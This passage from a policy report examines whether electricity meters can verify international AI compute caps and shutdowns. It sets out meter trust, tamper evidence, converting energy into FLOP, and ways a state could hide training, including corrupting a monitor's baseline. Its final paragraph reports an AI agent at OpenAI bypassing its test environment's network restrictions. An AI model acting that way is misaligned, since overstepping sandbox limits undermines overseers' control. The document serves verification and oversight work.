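Inspectors could narrow down the cause of a gap by calculating the balance for each hour. A gap caused by a faulty hall meter would rise and fall with that hall's load, whereas one caused by an undeclared room would probably follow the room's own schedule, perhaps starting abruptly. The meters' clocks would have to agree, or a change in load near the end of an hour could appear on only one side of the equation. Inspectors could also ask the operators to switch off one feeder at a time and check that both sides fall by the same amount.

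Undeclared chips can go undetected even when the metered supply matches the metered use. The totals still match if the operators install the chips in a metered hall, where their electricity is counted in both, or in a secret room with its own supply, where it is counted in neither. Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the metered power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output. Almost all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, so if the meters show 500 megawatts and the site steadily gives off 600, it has an unmetered supply.

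### Why neither side would accept the other's meter

If the inspected state supplied the meters, it could build them to read low or to replay old readings on command. If the inspectorate supplied them, the inspected state would let a rival put electronics into its most valuable data centers. Baker and colleagues warn that such devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that a state can never trust a processor made abroad, even after inspecting it, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden changes.

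Both sides could agree on a common design. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues recommend devices that are as simple as possible, identical for all parties and open for everyone to examine. The inspected state would watch the manufacture and assembly, scan the finished devices, and physically limit what they could transmit. Limiting transmission would be fairly easy for a meter that has no radio or network connection and that inspectors read on site.

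One option is for each state to install a meter that it has built itself, so that neither has to trust the other's chips. The output of the same current transformer would flow through one meter and then the other, and both would measure the same voltage. A current transformer is a coil of wire around an iron ring and contains no software, so both sides could examine it thoroughly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for monitoring a data center's network traffic, in which passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibers.

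Ordinary billing already uses duplicate meters. Another panel in npower's diagram shows a main meter and a check meter. One operator is responsible for both, so the check meter protects against faults but not dishonesty. It would protect against dishonesty too if two rival states were each responsible for one of the meters.

Two class 0.2 meters working within specification could differ by up to 4 megawatts at a load of one gigawatt. A larger difference would show that something was wrong with at least one of them, but not which one. Because the meters share their transformers, a resistor across a current transformer would lower both readings equally, so the transformers and their wiring need separate protection.

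### Seals, cameras, dismantling and signatures

A broken seal shows that someone has opened the meter case or the transformer terminals. Seals are routine in billing, and Elexon's *Code of Practice 1*, which covers circuits rated above 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly 100 megawatts), has a section on them. But a seal does not stop anyone from opening the case, and a capable state might be able to forge one. Tampering also goes unnoticed until somebody inspects the seal.

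Cameras can show who approached the equipment and what they did. Data centers already have security cameras, but an inspectorate would need its own, in tamper-evident housings. The working draft *A system overview* uses seals only to supplement other defences. In its design, cameras, sensors or guards from varied backgrounds would watch the equipment continuously, because full protection against tampering by a highly capable opponent is unlikely in the near future.

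Dismantling a meter can reveal parts that are not in the agreed design but may leave the meter unusable. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the inspected state take apart only a random sample. If the inspectorate had altered 5% of the 4,600 rack meters, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered meter.

Sampling is less effective for the few meters at the grid connection, where one altered unit could be enough. For these meters, the supplier could deliver ten identical units and let the other side choose two at random for installation and dismantle the rest. A supplier that altered one unit would have a 20% chance of getting it installed and an 80% chance of having it found. Altering more units to improve those odds would make the other side even more likely to find one.

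To protect the data after measurement, the meter uses a secret key to calculate a code, called a signature, from each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the reading came from that meter and that nobody has changed it since. If each reading also includes the time and a sequence number, a deletion leaves a visible gap. But if someone has tampered with the current transformer, the meter will produce a valid signature for a false reading.

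*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes using signed hashes to verify records of network traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the record changes but does not reveal the record's contents. The inspected state would keep the records and send only the hashes. The inspectorate could later pick some records at random, examine them in a secure facility, and use the hashes to check whether anyone had altered those records. The same method could work for detailed power readings if a state considered them too revealing to hand over.

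These protections do not have to be perfect. The draft assumes that a state that cheats wants to stay hidden, so cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection times the harm the state would suffer from exposure exceeds the expected gain. This argument is weaker if the state can blame a broken seal or an invalid signature on a malfunction. The draft therefore proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice.

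### What researchers have built so far

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a sensor much smaller than a substation meter, a flexible coil clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 1,610 five-second traces of the chip's current, 680 of them while it ran training disguised as inference. On the undisguised traces, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were not in its training data. The results hardly changed when they cut the sampling rate from 10 million samples a second to about 39,000, so cheaper recording equipment might be enough.

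Gargiulo and Kulp did not build a tamper-resistant version of the sensor. They write that an inspectorate would need physical access to the hardware, a protected way to read the sensor, and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of Scher and Thiergart's baseline method, using the same type of coil on one H200. Kimpson trained software to recognize the current drawn during permitted work (answering requests, reading prompts and sitting idle), then used a second set of recordings to set how unusual a signal had to be to count as suspicious. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training inserted into periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

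Kimpson then corrupted the baseline, as a dishonest operator might. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training entirely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no sign that it had failed.

An honest mistake could have a similar effect. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the first set of recordings but included them in the second, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Kimpson exposed this mistake by testing the monitor on ordinary training, only 0.17% of which it flagged. But the monitor with the corrupted threshold would have passed this test, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the baseline recordings, make them over several days, and test the monitor with work that closely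 resembles what a cheat would run. Seals and signatures on the sensor would not replace any of these steps.

Neither experiment measured power in watts. The coil responds only to variations in current faster than 34 cycles a second and does not measure voltage. Its readings can help identify the type of work a chip is doing but could not be used in an energy balance. Both experiments also used a single chip, and Kimpson's used one small model with 168 million parameters, so they do not show how well one sensor would work on a rack of 72 chips doing different jobs.

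This kind of detection has been tested only in simulation for meters that cover a rack or a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues expect a meter that inspectors could realistically add to an existing data center to take about ten readings a second, roughly a million times fewer than the coil in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. Kimpson's team included a calibration error, an averaging window and random noise in the simulated meter, but had no measurements from a real site with many chips.

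Engineers have started on larger pilots, though power meters are a small part of them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses network taps and re-runs declared work, while power analysis is a separate project. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including the failures.

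The jointly trusted meter is still a proposal. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, where participants discussed open-source sensor designs and tamper detection, but the work on power signatures was at an early stage. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports from a smaller workshop that off-the-shelf parts are good enough for small but realistic demonstrations of network taps, and that a shortage of people and money is holding the field back. A substation meter would need less new development than a network tap, since the transformers, accuracy classes and calibration methods already exist. Nobody in these projects has yet reported a test in which one team tries to falsify the readings of a sealed pair of meters and another tries to catch it.

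## What can a meter say about a compute cap?

Even a meter that both states trust completely measures only megawatt-hours, whereas the proposed caps limit the number of operations, so the inspectorate has to convert energy into computation. The arithmetic is simple, but two of its three inputs depend on how the operators use their chips, which is what the inspectorate is trying to find out.

### From megawatt-hours to operations

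The number of operations a site performs is the product of three quantities:

operations = IT energy × peak operations per joule × utilisation

A joule is one watt for one second, so a gigawatt-hour is 3.6 trillion joules. Suppose a site full of H100s uses one gigawatt-hour.

1. With Google's average PUE of 1.09, about 3.3 trillion joules reach the computers.
2. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. That is 1,275 watts per chip. At 990 trillion operations a second, each joule pays for about 780 billion operations.
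3. At peak speed, the chips would therefore perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations.
4. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 10^24.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to treat each H100 as a load of 1.4 kilowatts at the site's meter (1,275 watts times 1.09) that performs 400 trillion operations a second. EPRI gives about 1.5 kilowatts for large clusters, and Parshall uses 1.6 for small ones, with a bigger allowance for cooling. These higher loads would raise the energy needed for a given run by 7% and 14%.

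A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, uses about one gigawatt-hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size used for recent leading models, uses about 100 gigawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt site at full load could finish the smaller run in an hour and the larger one in four days. Over a year the site would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, of which the smaller run would account for about 0.01% and the larger one about 1%.

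### Why the inspectorate needs an upper bound

These figures describe a typical operator, but a state that wanted to break the cap might achieve higher utilisation. Suppose a site has used 0.8 gigawatt-hours and the cap is 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the site would have performed about 8 × 10^23 operations and stayed within the cap, but at 60% it would have performed about 1.2 × 10^24 and exceeded it.

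The inspectorate therefore has to assume the best efficiency the operator could plausibly achieve, which gives an upper bound on the computation. If that bound is below the cap, the reading confirms that the site complied. A bound above the cap doesn't show a violation, because the chips may have spent much of their time waiting for data.

Meter readings do little to narrow down utilisation, because an operator could double the computation by raising utilisation and barely change the reading. EPRI puts utilisation at 30–40% in most large training runs, so it could rise by a factor of about 2.5 before reaching 100%. EPRI expects such a rise to have only a minor effect on power, since AI servers already draw around 70% of their rated power on average.

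Numerical precision causes a similar problem. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or, less exactly, in 8, and an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast for the same rated power. EPRI warns that developers may not get the full benefit, because lower precision can make training less effective or reduce utilisation. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. An agreement would have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation towards the cap. The figures below assume that it does.

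Newer chips also perform more computation per joule. Parshall calculates that a server with four of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly half as much as an H100 server. The table applies the same PUE of 1.09 to the GB200. For comparison, it includes the Ascend chips at Huawei's Horinger site, using the industry average PUE of 1.44 and a utilisation of 30%.

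| Chips and method | Site power per H100-equivalent | Energy for 10^24 FLOP | Energy for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 3.0 kW | 2.8 GWh | 280 GWh | 12 days |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% | 1.4 kW | 1.0 GWh | 98 GWh | 4 days |
| H100, 8-bit, 40% | 1.4 kW | 0.49 GWh | 49 GWh | 2 days |
| GB200, 16-bit, 40% | 0.72 kW | 0.51 GWh | 51 GWh | 2 days |
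| GB200, 8-bit, 40% | 0.72 kW | 0.25 GWh | 25 GWh | 25 hours |
| GB200, 8-bit, 90% | 0.72 kW | 0.11 GWh | 11 GWh | 11 hours |

The energy for the same run varies by a factor of 25 from the top of the table to the bottom. The H100 figures can be roughly checked against Parshall's calculation that about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts for 740 days, could complete 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit at 40% utilisation. That comes to 0.57 gigawatt-hours per 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the 0.49 in the table because Parshall allows more for cooling.

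The 90% in the bottom row is the highest utilisation that Baker and colleagues mention for any workload, and large training runs fall well short of it. The inspectorate might still want that margin, because all the Nvidia rows assume that servers draw their full rated power, and Parshall cites measurements in which the heaviest jobs averaged at most 76% of it. For such jobs, an inspector who used the rating would underestimate the operations per joule by about a quarter. Chips at 68% utilisation in servers drawing 76% of their rated power would match the bottom row.

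The two states would have to negotiate the efficiency that the inspectorate assumes. Both an honest state and one that planned to cheat would want a low figure, because it would make their energy use look less suspicious.

### Limits that an energy reading can confirm

A meter's upper bound on computing works well for checking a limit on total capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an agreement can set its threshold either in operations or in operations per second, which measures capacity. Suppose an agreement limits a site to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even GB200s in servers running at 76% of their rated power would draw about 55 megawatts at that capacity. If the site's demand never rises above 50 megawatts, its operators cannot have been using more capacity than the agreement allows, even if they own extra chips.

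The same reasoning can be used to confirm that a site stayed within a yearly limit on its total computation. Under the assumptions in the table's bottom row, a site that used 50 gigawatt-hours performed at most about 4.5 × 10^26 operations, no matter how its operators divided them among jobs.

A cap on the size of a single run is much harder to confirm. The inspectorate can use a site's energy total to rule out a run above the cap only if all the site's work combined stayed below it. The inspectorate also has to decide how long a period the total should cover, because a developer can save a half-trained model and resume training months later.

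Parshall uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting, which comes from researchers at Epoch AI. If a run takes too long, a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. The formula is

longest run in years = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. At today's rates, which Parshall puts at factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year, the answer is about four and a half months. Under an agreement like MIRI's, Parshall assumes growth of only 6%, 50% and 3% a year, and the answer rises to about two years. By slowing progress, the agreement would make it worthwhile for a cheat to spread a run over a longer time at lower power.

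Dividing the energy in the table's bottom row by each of these periods gives the highest average power a site could draw for its energy total to rule out a forbidden run.

| Cap on one run | Over four and a half months | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 34 kW | 6 kW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.4 MW | 630 kW |

Six kilowatts would power GB200s equivalent to about nine H100s. The MIRI draft requires states to declare clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so almost any declared cluster in regular use would use too much energy for the metered total to prove compliance with the 10^24 ceiling.

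Energy records would be more useful with a cap of 10^26. Under the procedure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors first exclude computers that could not support a large training run and then concentrate on the rest. They could exclude a site that averaged 500 kilowatts for two years if its operators could not pool its chips with those at other sites.

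A large site could qualify too if its operators had switched nearly all of it off. Leaving the chips idle with the power on would not be enough. In their simulation of a data center, Kimpson and colleagues assume that each accelerator board draws a constant 250 watts, plus up to 850 watts for its workload. A one-gigawatt site with the same proportions would draw about 230 megawatts with every chip idle. The operators could produce the same reading by switching off three-quarters of the chips and running the others at full power. If the running chips were H100s, they could complete a 10^26 run in 18 days.

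### The meter's own error, in chips

A class 0.2 meter can be wrong by 2 megawatts at one gigawatt, which is enough to power about 1,400 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. At 40% utilisation, those chips would together perform 5.7 × 10^17 operations a second, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks and 10^26 in more than five years. GB200s working in 8-bit on the same power would take five days and 17 months respectively. Including the errors of the voltage and current transformers, a realistic total is 3.5 megawatts, which would power enough H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

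A meter that consistently read low could therefore hide a training run at the MIRI ceiling, but an operator who wanted to cheat would rarely need one. The inspectorate could notice a 2-megawatt discrepancy only if it knew the site's expected power draw to within 2 megawatts. Epoch AI gives 60–80% of capacity as the typical range, which at a one-gigawatt site is 200 megawatts wide, a hundred times the meter's error. Operators could raise the load from 600 to 800 megawatts without leaving that range, and the extra power would be enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run on H100s in about five hours.

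A patient cheat could stay well within that range. The 32 megawatts in Parshall's example, which would produce a model ten times the size of a 10^26 run in two years, is about 3% of a gigawatt site's supply. A more accurate meter would not help much, because it would remove an error of 0.2% from a calculation in which the utilisation estimate alone could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Is energy a reasonable estimate of FLOP?

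Wasil and colleagues expect energy to give a reasonable approximation of FLOP. Whether it does depends on what else the state knows and how honest the operator is.

If the operator of a declared site full of GB200s truthfully reports that it is training a model in 16-bit, the inspectorate can estimate the site's compute reasonably well. It knows the chips from the register and the IT load from sub-meters. If utilisation is between 30% and 40%, an estimate that assumes 35% will be within about 15% of the true figure. But this estimate relies on the operator's account of the work, which the inspectorate was supposed to verify.

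An energy total sets an upper limit on a site's computation but almost no lower limit. If the inspectorate relies only on the register and the meter, the operator may have used 8-bit operations at any utilisation up to 90%, and the true figure could be about five times the estimate. The true figure could also be far below the estimate, because utilisation can fall below 1%. A site that answers requests all day may therefore perform a small fraction of the operations that training would perform with the same energy.

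The estimate is least reliable for a foreign site that the state observes only from outside, which is the case Wasil and colleagues had in mind. The state would also not know which chips the site uses, so the whole range in the table above would apply.

Energy is a better guide to whether a data center is larger than the agreement allows, because size depends less on how the operator uses the chips. A site that draws 700 megawatts at full load has a capacity of about 230,000 H100-equivalents if it uses Ascend chips and 970,000 if it uses GB200s. An observer who knew only the power draw would have to assume the less efficient chips, so a site of GB200s could exceed the limit about fourfold before the observer could prove a violation. Wasil and colleagues warn that the method may catch only large violations, and the fourfold figure is a rough estimate of how large. Most of that gap disappears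 at a declared site, where inspectors can check the chips.

Better reporting could in principle narrow the range. Nowicka recommends that large AI sites in Europe disclose their utilisation and the computation they perform per megawatt-hour, with third-party verification. The recommendation is meant to discourage operators from wasting scarce grid capacity, so they would want to report high figures. The inspectorate could not simply reuse these figures for a compute cap, because operators would then want to report low ones to make their energy use look like less computation.

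Faster readings, such as those Kimpson and colleagues use, could provide evidence about the type of work rather than the amount.

### Writing the cap in megawatts

An agreement could limit electricity directly, which would avoid having to convert meter readings into compute. A cap of, say, 100 megawatts per site would require no assumptions about utilisation or precision, and both states could check compliance with the same meter. Operators would not have to disclose anything about their models. Grid connections already have a contracted maximum, so at sites without their own generators the cap could be written into the connection terms, which utilities know how to enforce.

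The research proposals for international agreements discussed so far do not take this approach, and neither does a recent proposal for slowing AI companies, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). It would have companies log the GPU-hours used by every workload, then shift GPU-hours away from research on more capable models. In its example, such research falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%. The company's chips could stay just as busy, so its electricity meter might record no change. Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could keep the error in this kind of accounting to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

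The nearest existing limits on electricity protect congested grids and have nothing to do with the dangers of AI. According to Nowicka, Ireland has a de facto moratorium on new data centers in Dublin until 2028, and the Netherlands and Frankfurt have effectively banned new connections until at least 2030. These restrictions apply to new sites and do not limit what existing ones compute.

A cap in megawatts limits how fast a site can compute but lets it run all year. With H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit, a 100-megawatt site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about six weeks. If the cap were instead set in megawatt-hours, a site could use its whole allowance in a short period. A one-gigawatt site allowed 100 gigawatt-hours a year could complete one such run in just over four days. Negotiators could combine the two limits. They could also apply the cap to the IT load rather than the whole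 site, so that operators couldn't gain computing capacity by improving their cooling. That gain would be small, since EPRI calculates that even a perfect PUE would save Google only about 9% of its power and less efficient large operators about 20%.

A state could evade a cap on each site by dividing a forbidden training run among ten sites that each obeyed the limit. EPRI reports that developers have demonstrated synchronised training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. A cap on the state's total electricity for AI would prevent this evasion if the state had declared all its sites.

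The larger difficulty is that an energy cap applies equally to all computation. A year of ChatGPT answers takes very roughly as many operations as training a leading model, so a cap high enough to keep such a service running would also allow a forbidden training run if the operator suspended the service. To rule out a training run of 10^26 operations by energy alone, the cap would have to be about 11 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 1.3 megawatts over a year. An energy cap is therefore unsuitable for an agreement that allows inference and forbids training, though it would suit one that aims to shrink the AI industry as a whole.

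### How better chips and algorithms erode a cap

Suppose two states agree on a fixed cap of 100 megawatts. EPRI finds that AI chips have become 26–40% more efficient each year and uses 33% as its baseline for the future. At that rate, the same 100 megawatts would support about four times as much computation after five years. If developers also switched to 8-bit training and got the full benefit, EPRI estimates that efficiency would grow 52% a year, which would support about eight times as much computation after five years. EPRI also cites an estimate that processors of the current kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient before reaching physical limits.

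Better algorithms add to this, since they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. A cap in FLOP is exposed only to the improvement in algorithms. A cap in megawatts is exposed to the improvement in both. The table shows how much more a developer could achieve under a fixed cap after five years, first with EPRI's baseline for chips and a threefold yearly gain in algorithms, and then with the slower rates that Parshall assumes under an agreement. (Parshall's 6% refers to computing per dollar, and the table assumes that computing per joule would improve at the same pace.)

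| Yearly gains | From algorithms (erodes a FLOP cap) | From chips | Both (erodes an energy cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 33%, algorithms 3× | 240× | 4× | 1,000× |
| Chips 6%, algorithms 50% | 8× | 1.3× | 10× |

If recent trends continue, the states would have to cut the energy cap by 75% every year to hold AI ability constant, taking it from 100 megawatts to about 100 kilowatts after five years. At the slower rates, a yearly cut of 37% would be enough. In both cases, better algorithms are the main reason a fixed cap becomes less effective, so whether the agreement slows research matters more than whether it sets the cap in FLOP or megawatts.

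A power cap would also strengthen the incentive to make chips more efficient, because that would be the only legal way to compute more. The MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research would limit this effect. Negotiators could instead adjust the cap for the efficiency of each site's chips. Inspectors would then need to know which chips each site had, and with that information they could limit computing capacity directly.

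Recent evidence suggests that a cap set at the level of today's leading models may already be too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit, training each of those models would have taken less than 100 gigawatt-hours, or about 1% of what a one-gigawatt site uses in a year. On GB200s in 8-bit, a one-gigawatt site could have trained any one of them in about a day.

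The energy used to develop the models was probably several times higher, because AI companies use most of their research computation for experiments and unreleased models. A limit on all of a company's development work would therefore cover more energy than a limit on its final runs and be somewhat easier to check.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own could miss some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size takes about ten gigawatt-hours on H100s, which a gigawatt site uses in ten hours.

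On LessWrong, the user backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. The statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest ones took more than 10^26 operations. Even three times that amount would use only about 3% of a gigawatt site's yearly energy.

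Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a falling threshold makes hidden sites much harder to find but does not in itself weaken the monitoring of declared ones, because inspectors there monitor each chip individually. But a meter measures the whole site, so each time the forbidden run becomes ten times smaller, its share of the site's energy does too, while the legitimate load stays the same.

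## Can meters confirm that a site has been shut down?

The strictest form of training pause would require operators to switch off their AI chips. Chips can't compute without electricity, so the inspectorate would only need to confirm that no power is reaching them. A meter on the right cable can show this well, and the inspectorate would not need to know how efficiently the chips work or what they are working on.

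### Why an early agreement might begin this way

An agreement can let chips keep running only if inspectors can check what the chips are doing, and most proposed methods for this are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the vast majority need years of research and development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows two to five more years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is somewhat more optimistic, although it makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and expects that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

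*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out what one of these methods would have to achieve. The method, inference verification, means checking that chips are only answering requests. The author would be confident that it slowed training substantially if it met at least one of three conditions:

- Operators can account for more than 95% of the chips' computation.
- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
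- Inspectors recompute enough of the outputs to cut the capacity for smuggling out hidden data below 0.01%.

The author knows of no prototype that meets any of them.

Governments might not have years to wait. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sketches a scenario that starts after a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments. States that agreed to a pause then would have to use the tools they already had. Switching off a site requires breakers, seals and meters, which are ordinary electrical equipment. The MIRI draft mentions an alternative timetable in which states would declare all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days. That is probably too little time to install and test a new monitoring system, but enough to shut a site down. Article VII would also require operators to switch off any chips whose use the coalition could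 not verify.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states would not have to go this far, because inspectors working alongside laboratory and data center staff could already make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. The inspectors would question employees and examine the hardware, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks. This could work at a commercial site whose owner accepts foreign inspectors among the staff. It would be harder at a military site, where a state might prefer to switch the chips off and show inspectors only the electrical rooms.

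### Idle, standby and disconnected

"Off" can mean several things in a data center. A site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers draws about 140 megawatts when in use.

| State | What still has power | Approximate load |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Everything | 140 MW |
| Idle | All the chips, but they have no work | 32 MW |
| Standby | A small controller in each server; the AI chips are off | 1 MW |
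| Disconnected | Nothing beyond the open breaker | 0 |

The sensor on an idle H100 typically reports around 70 watts, a tenth of the chip's maximum, or 7 megawatts for all the chips at the site. The servers' processors, memory, network cards and fans add to this. The table's figure of 32 megawatts assumes that an idle site draws 23% of full power, as in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation. The real figure would vary with the type of server, so inspectors would have to measure it at each site. Even then, about 23,000 chips running at full power, with the rest switched off, would give the same reading as an idle site and could perform 10^24 FLOP in 31 hours.

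A server on standby looks off, but its controller stays on and can start the server on command, so somebody at a keyboard could start the whole site. The load in the table is based on 80 watts per server. Inspectors would again have to decide whether the reading matched the operators' explanation.

If the operators open the breakers that supply the computers, the reading on those cables should be zero. The inspectorate then doesn't need to estimate how much power the servers should draw. Most calibration errors don't matter either, since a meter that records every load 0.2% too low still reads zero when there is no load.

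A reading of zero is easy to interpret but also easy to fake, because if someone disconnects the current transformer, the meter shows zero however much current flows. Large meters also do not register loads below a threshold, typically about 0.1% of the rated current. On a 50-megawatt feeder, 50 kilowatts could therefore go unrecorded. That is enough to power about 36 H100s, though they would need more than two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

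A voltage sensor on the computers' side of the open breaker would show whether the cable is live, even if almost no current is flowing, and would detect a generator or battery connected beyond the breaker. On each visit, inspectors could pass a known test current through the current transformer and apply a test voltage to the sensor to confirm that both still work.

To confirm a shutdown, an inspectorate would also have to place its meters after the point where backup power joins the supply, because a data center can disconnect from the grid and keep its computers running on backup power while the grid meter reads zero. In July 2024, according to the blog post *field notes the data centre learns to flinch*, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to disconnect at once, which left the grid with 1,500 megawatts more than it needed.

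### The last megawatt

Suppose the operators of the 140-megawatt site say they have shut it down, but the meter at the grid connection still shows 1 megawatt. They explain that the building needs lighting, security systems and some cooling. This is plausible, and 1 megawatt is only 0.7% of what the site used before.

But the same megawatt could run about 700 H100s with their overheads. At 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about six weeks in 16-bit or three in 8-bit. If the building needed half of the power, the other half could run 350 chips, which would take twice as long. The residual load matters much less under a looser limit, because 700 H100s would take 11 years to reach 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit.

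The inspectorate already knows that the site is drawing a megawatt. It needs to know where the power goes, which a more accurate meter at the grid connection would not show. The building services normally have their own circuits, so inspectors can meter them separately from the feeders to the computer halls. If the site has been shut down, the services meter should show 1 megawatt and the hall meters zero.

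Large breakers often slide out of their cabinets on rails. Inspectors could have the operator slide out each hall's breaker, which leaves a visible gap in the circuit, and then seal the cabinet. They could also take away an essential part. To power the racks, the operator would then have to break a seal or run new cables from the building services. One megawatt at 480 volts is about 1,200 amperes, which requires several heavy cables, and an inspector walking through the halls would almost certainly see them.

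The inspectorate could also negotiate a lower residual load. A breaker that tripped above 100 kilowatts would limit the services circuit to about 70 H100s, which would need more than a year to perform 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision.

Visits then have to be frequent enough to catch a run before it ends. If inspectors arrive at random times, a 20-day run on the full megawatt has about a 5% chance of finishing without a visit when they come once a week on average, and about a 23% chance when they come once a fortnight. The visits also have to be at short notice, or the operators could remove the cables beforehand. And inspectors would need to check that the chips are still there, because the hall meters would read zero even if the state had moved every chip to another site.

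### How fast a site could restart

As a rough estimate, a shut-down site that staff had kept ready could resume training within a few hours, whereas one neglected for a year might take weeks. Closing a breaker takes a fraction of a second, and a server takes several minutes to start. Operators would have to restart the cooling before the servers, and they would probably have to add the load in stages to avoid disturbing the grid. Some parts would also fail after a long shutdown.

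Once running, 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours at 40% utilisation in 16-bit, or in less than three hours under the MIRI draft's faster assumptions. That draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. If the site took four hours to restart, a forbidden run of that size could finish before an inspector already at the airport reached the site. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 12 days, so an inspector could arrive early in the run.

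Under the lower ceiling, the other states might therefore learn of a violation from a remote alarm too late to prevent it. They could station inspectors at the site permanently or make a restart slower. Removing the heavy copper links behind the breakers, or the network cables between the servers, could delay it by days or weeks. Destroying the chips would delay it much longer. The MIRI draft notes that if states decommissioned both the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft nevertheless lets states keep their chips and relies on monitoring and enforcement to stop anyone who breaks the agreement.

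A meter that inspectors read only on site can't raise an alarm between visits. To monitor a shutdown, the device has to send out data, such as a signed message every ten minutes confirming that the feeder has no voltage. A missing message would count as an alarm, so cutting the communication line would also raise one. Because the message contains a single yes-or-no fact, the inspected state can easily check that the device isn't leaking anything else.

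The agreement would have to specify how long a meter can stop reporting before the inspectorate may respond, because communication lines also fail by accident. If the limit were 24 hours, the inspected state could cut the line, restart the site and finish a 10^24 FLOP training run before anyone was entitled to respond. If the meter had two separate links, such as a satellite and a cable, both would rarely fail by accident at the same time, so the limit could be an hour or less.

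Alarms inside a company can be faster still. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that OpenAI detected an AI agent that had bypassed its test environment's network restrictions on September 20, 2026. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Rival states would take longer to act on an alarm, because officials would have to rule out a fault and agree on a response.

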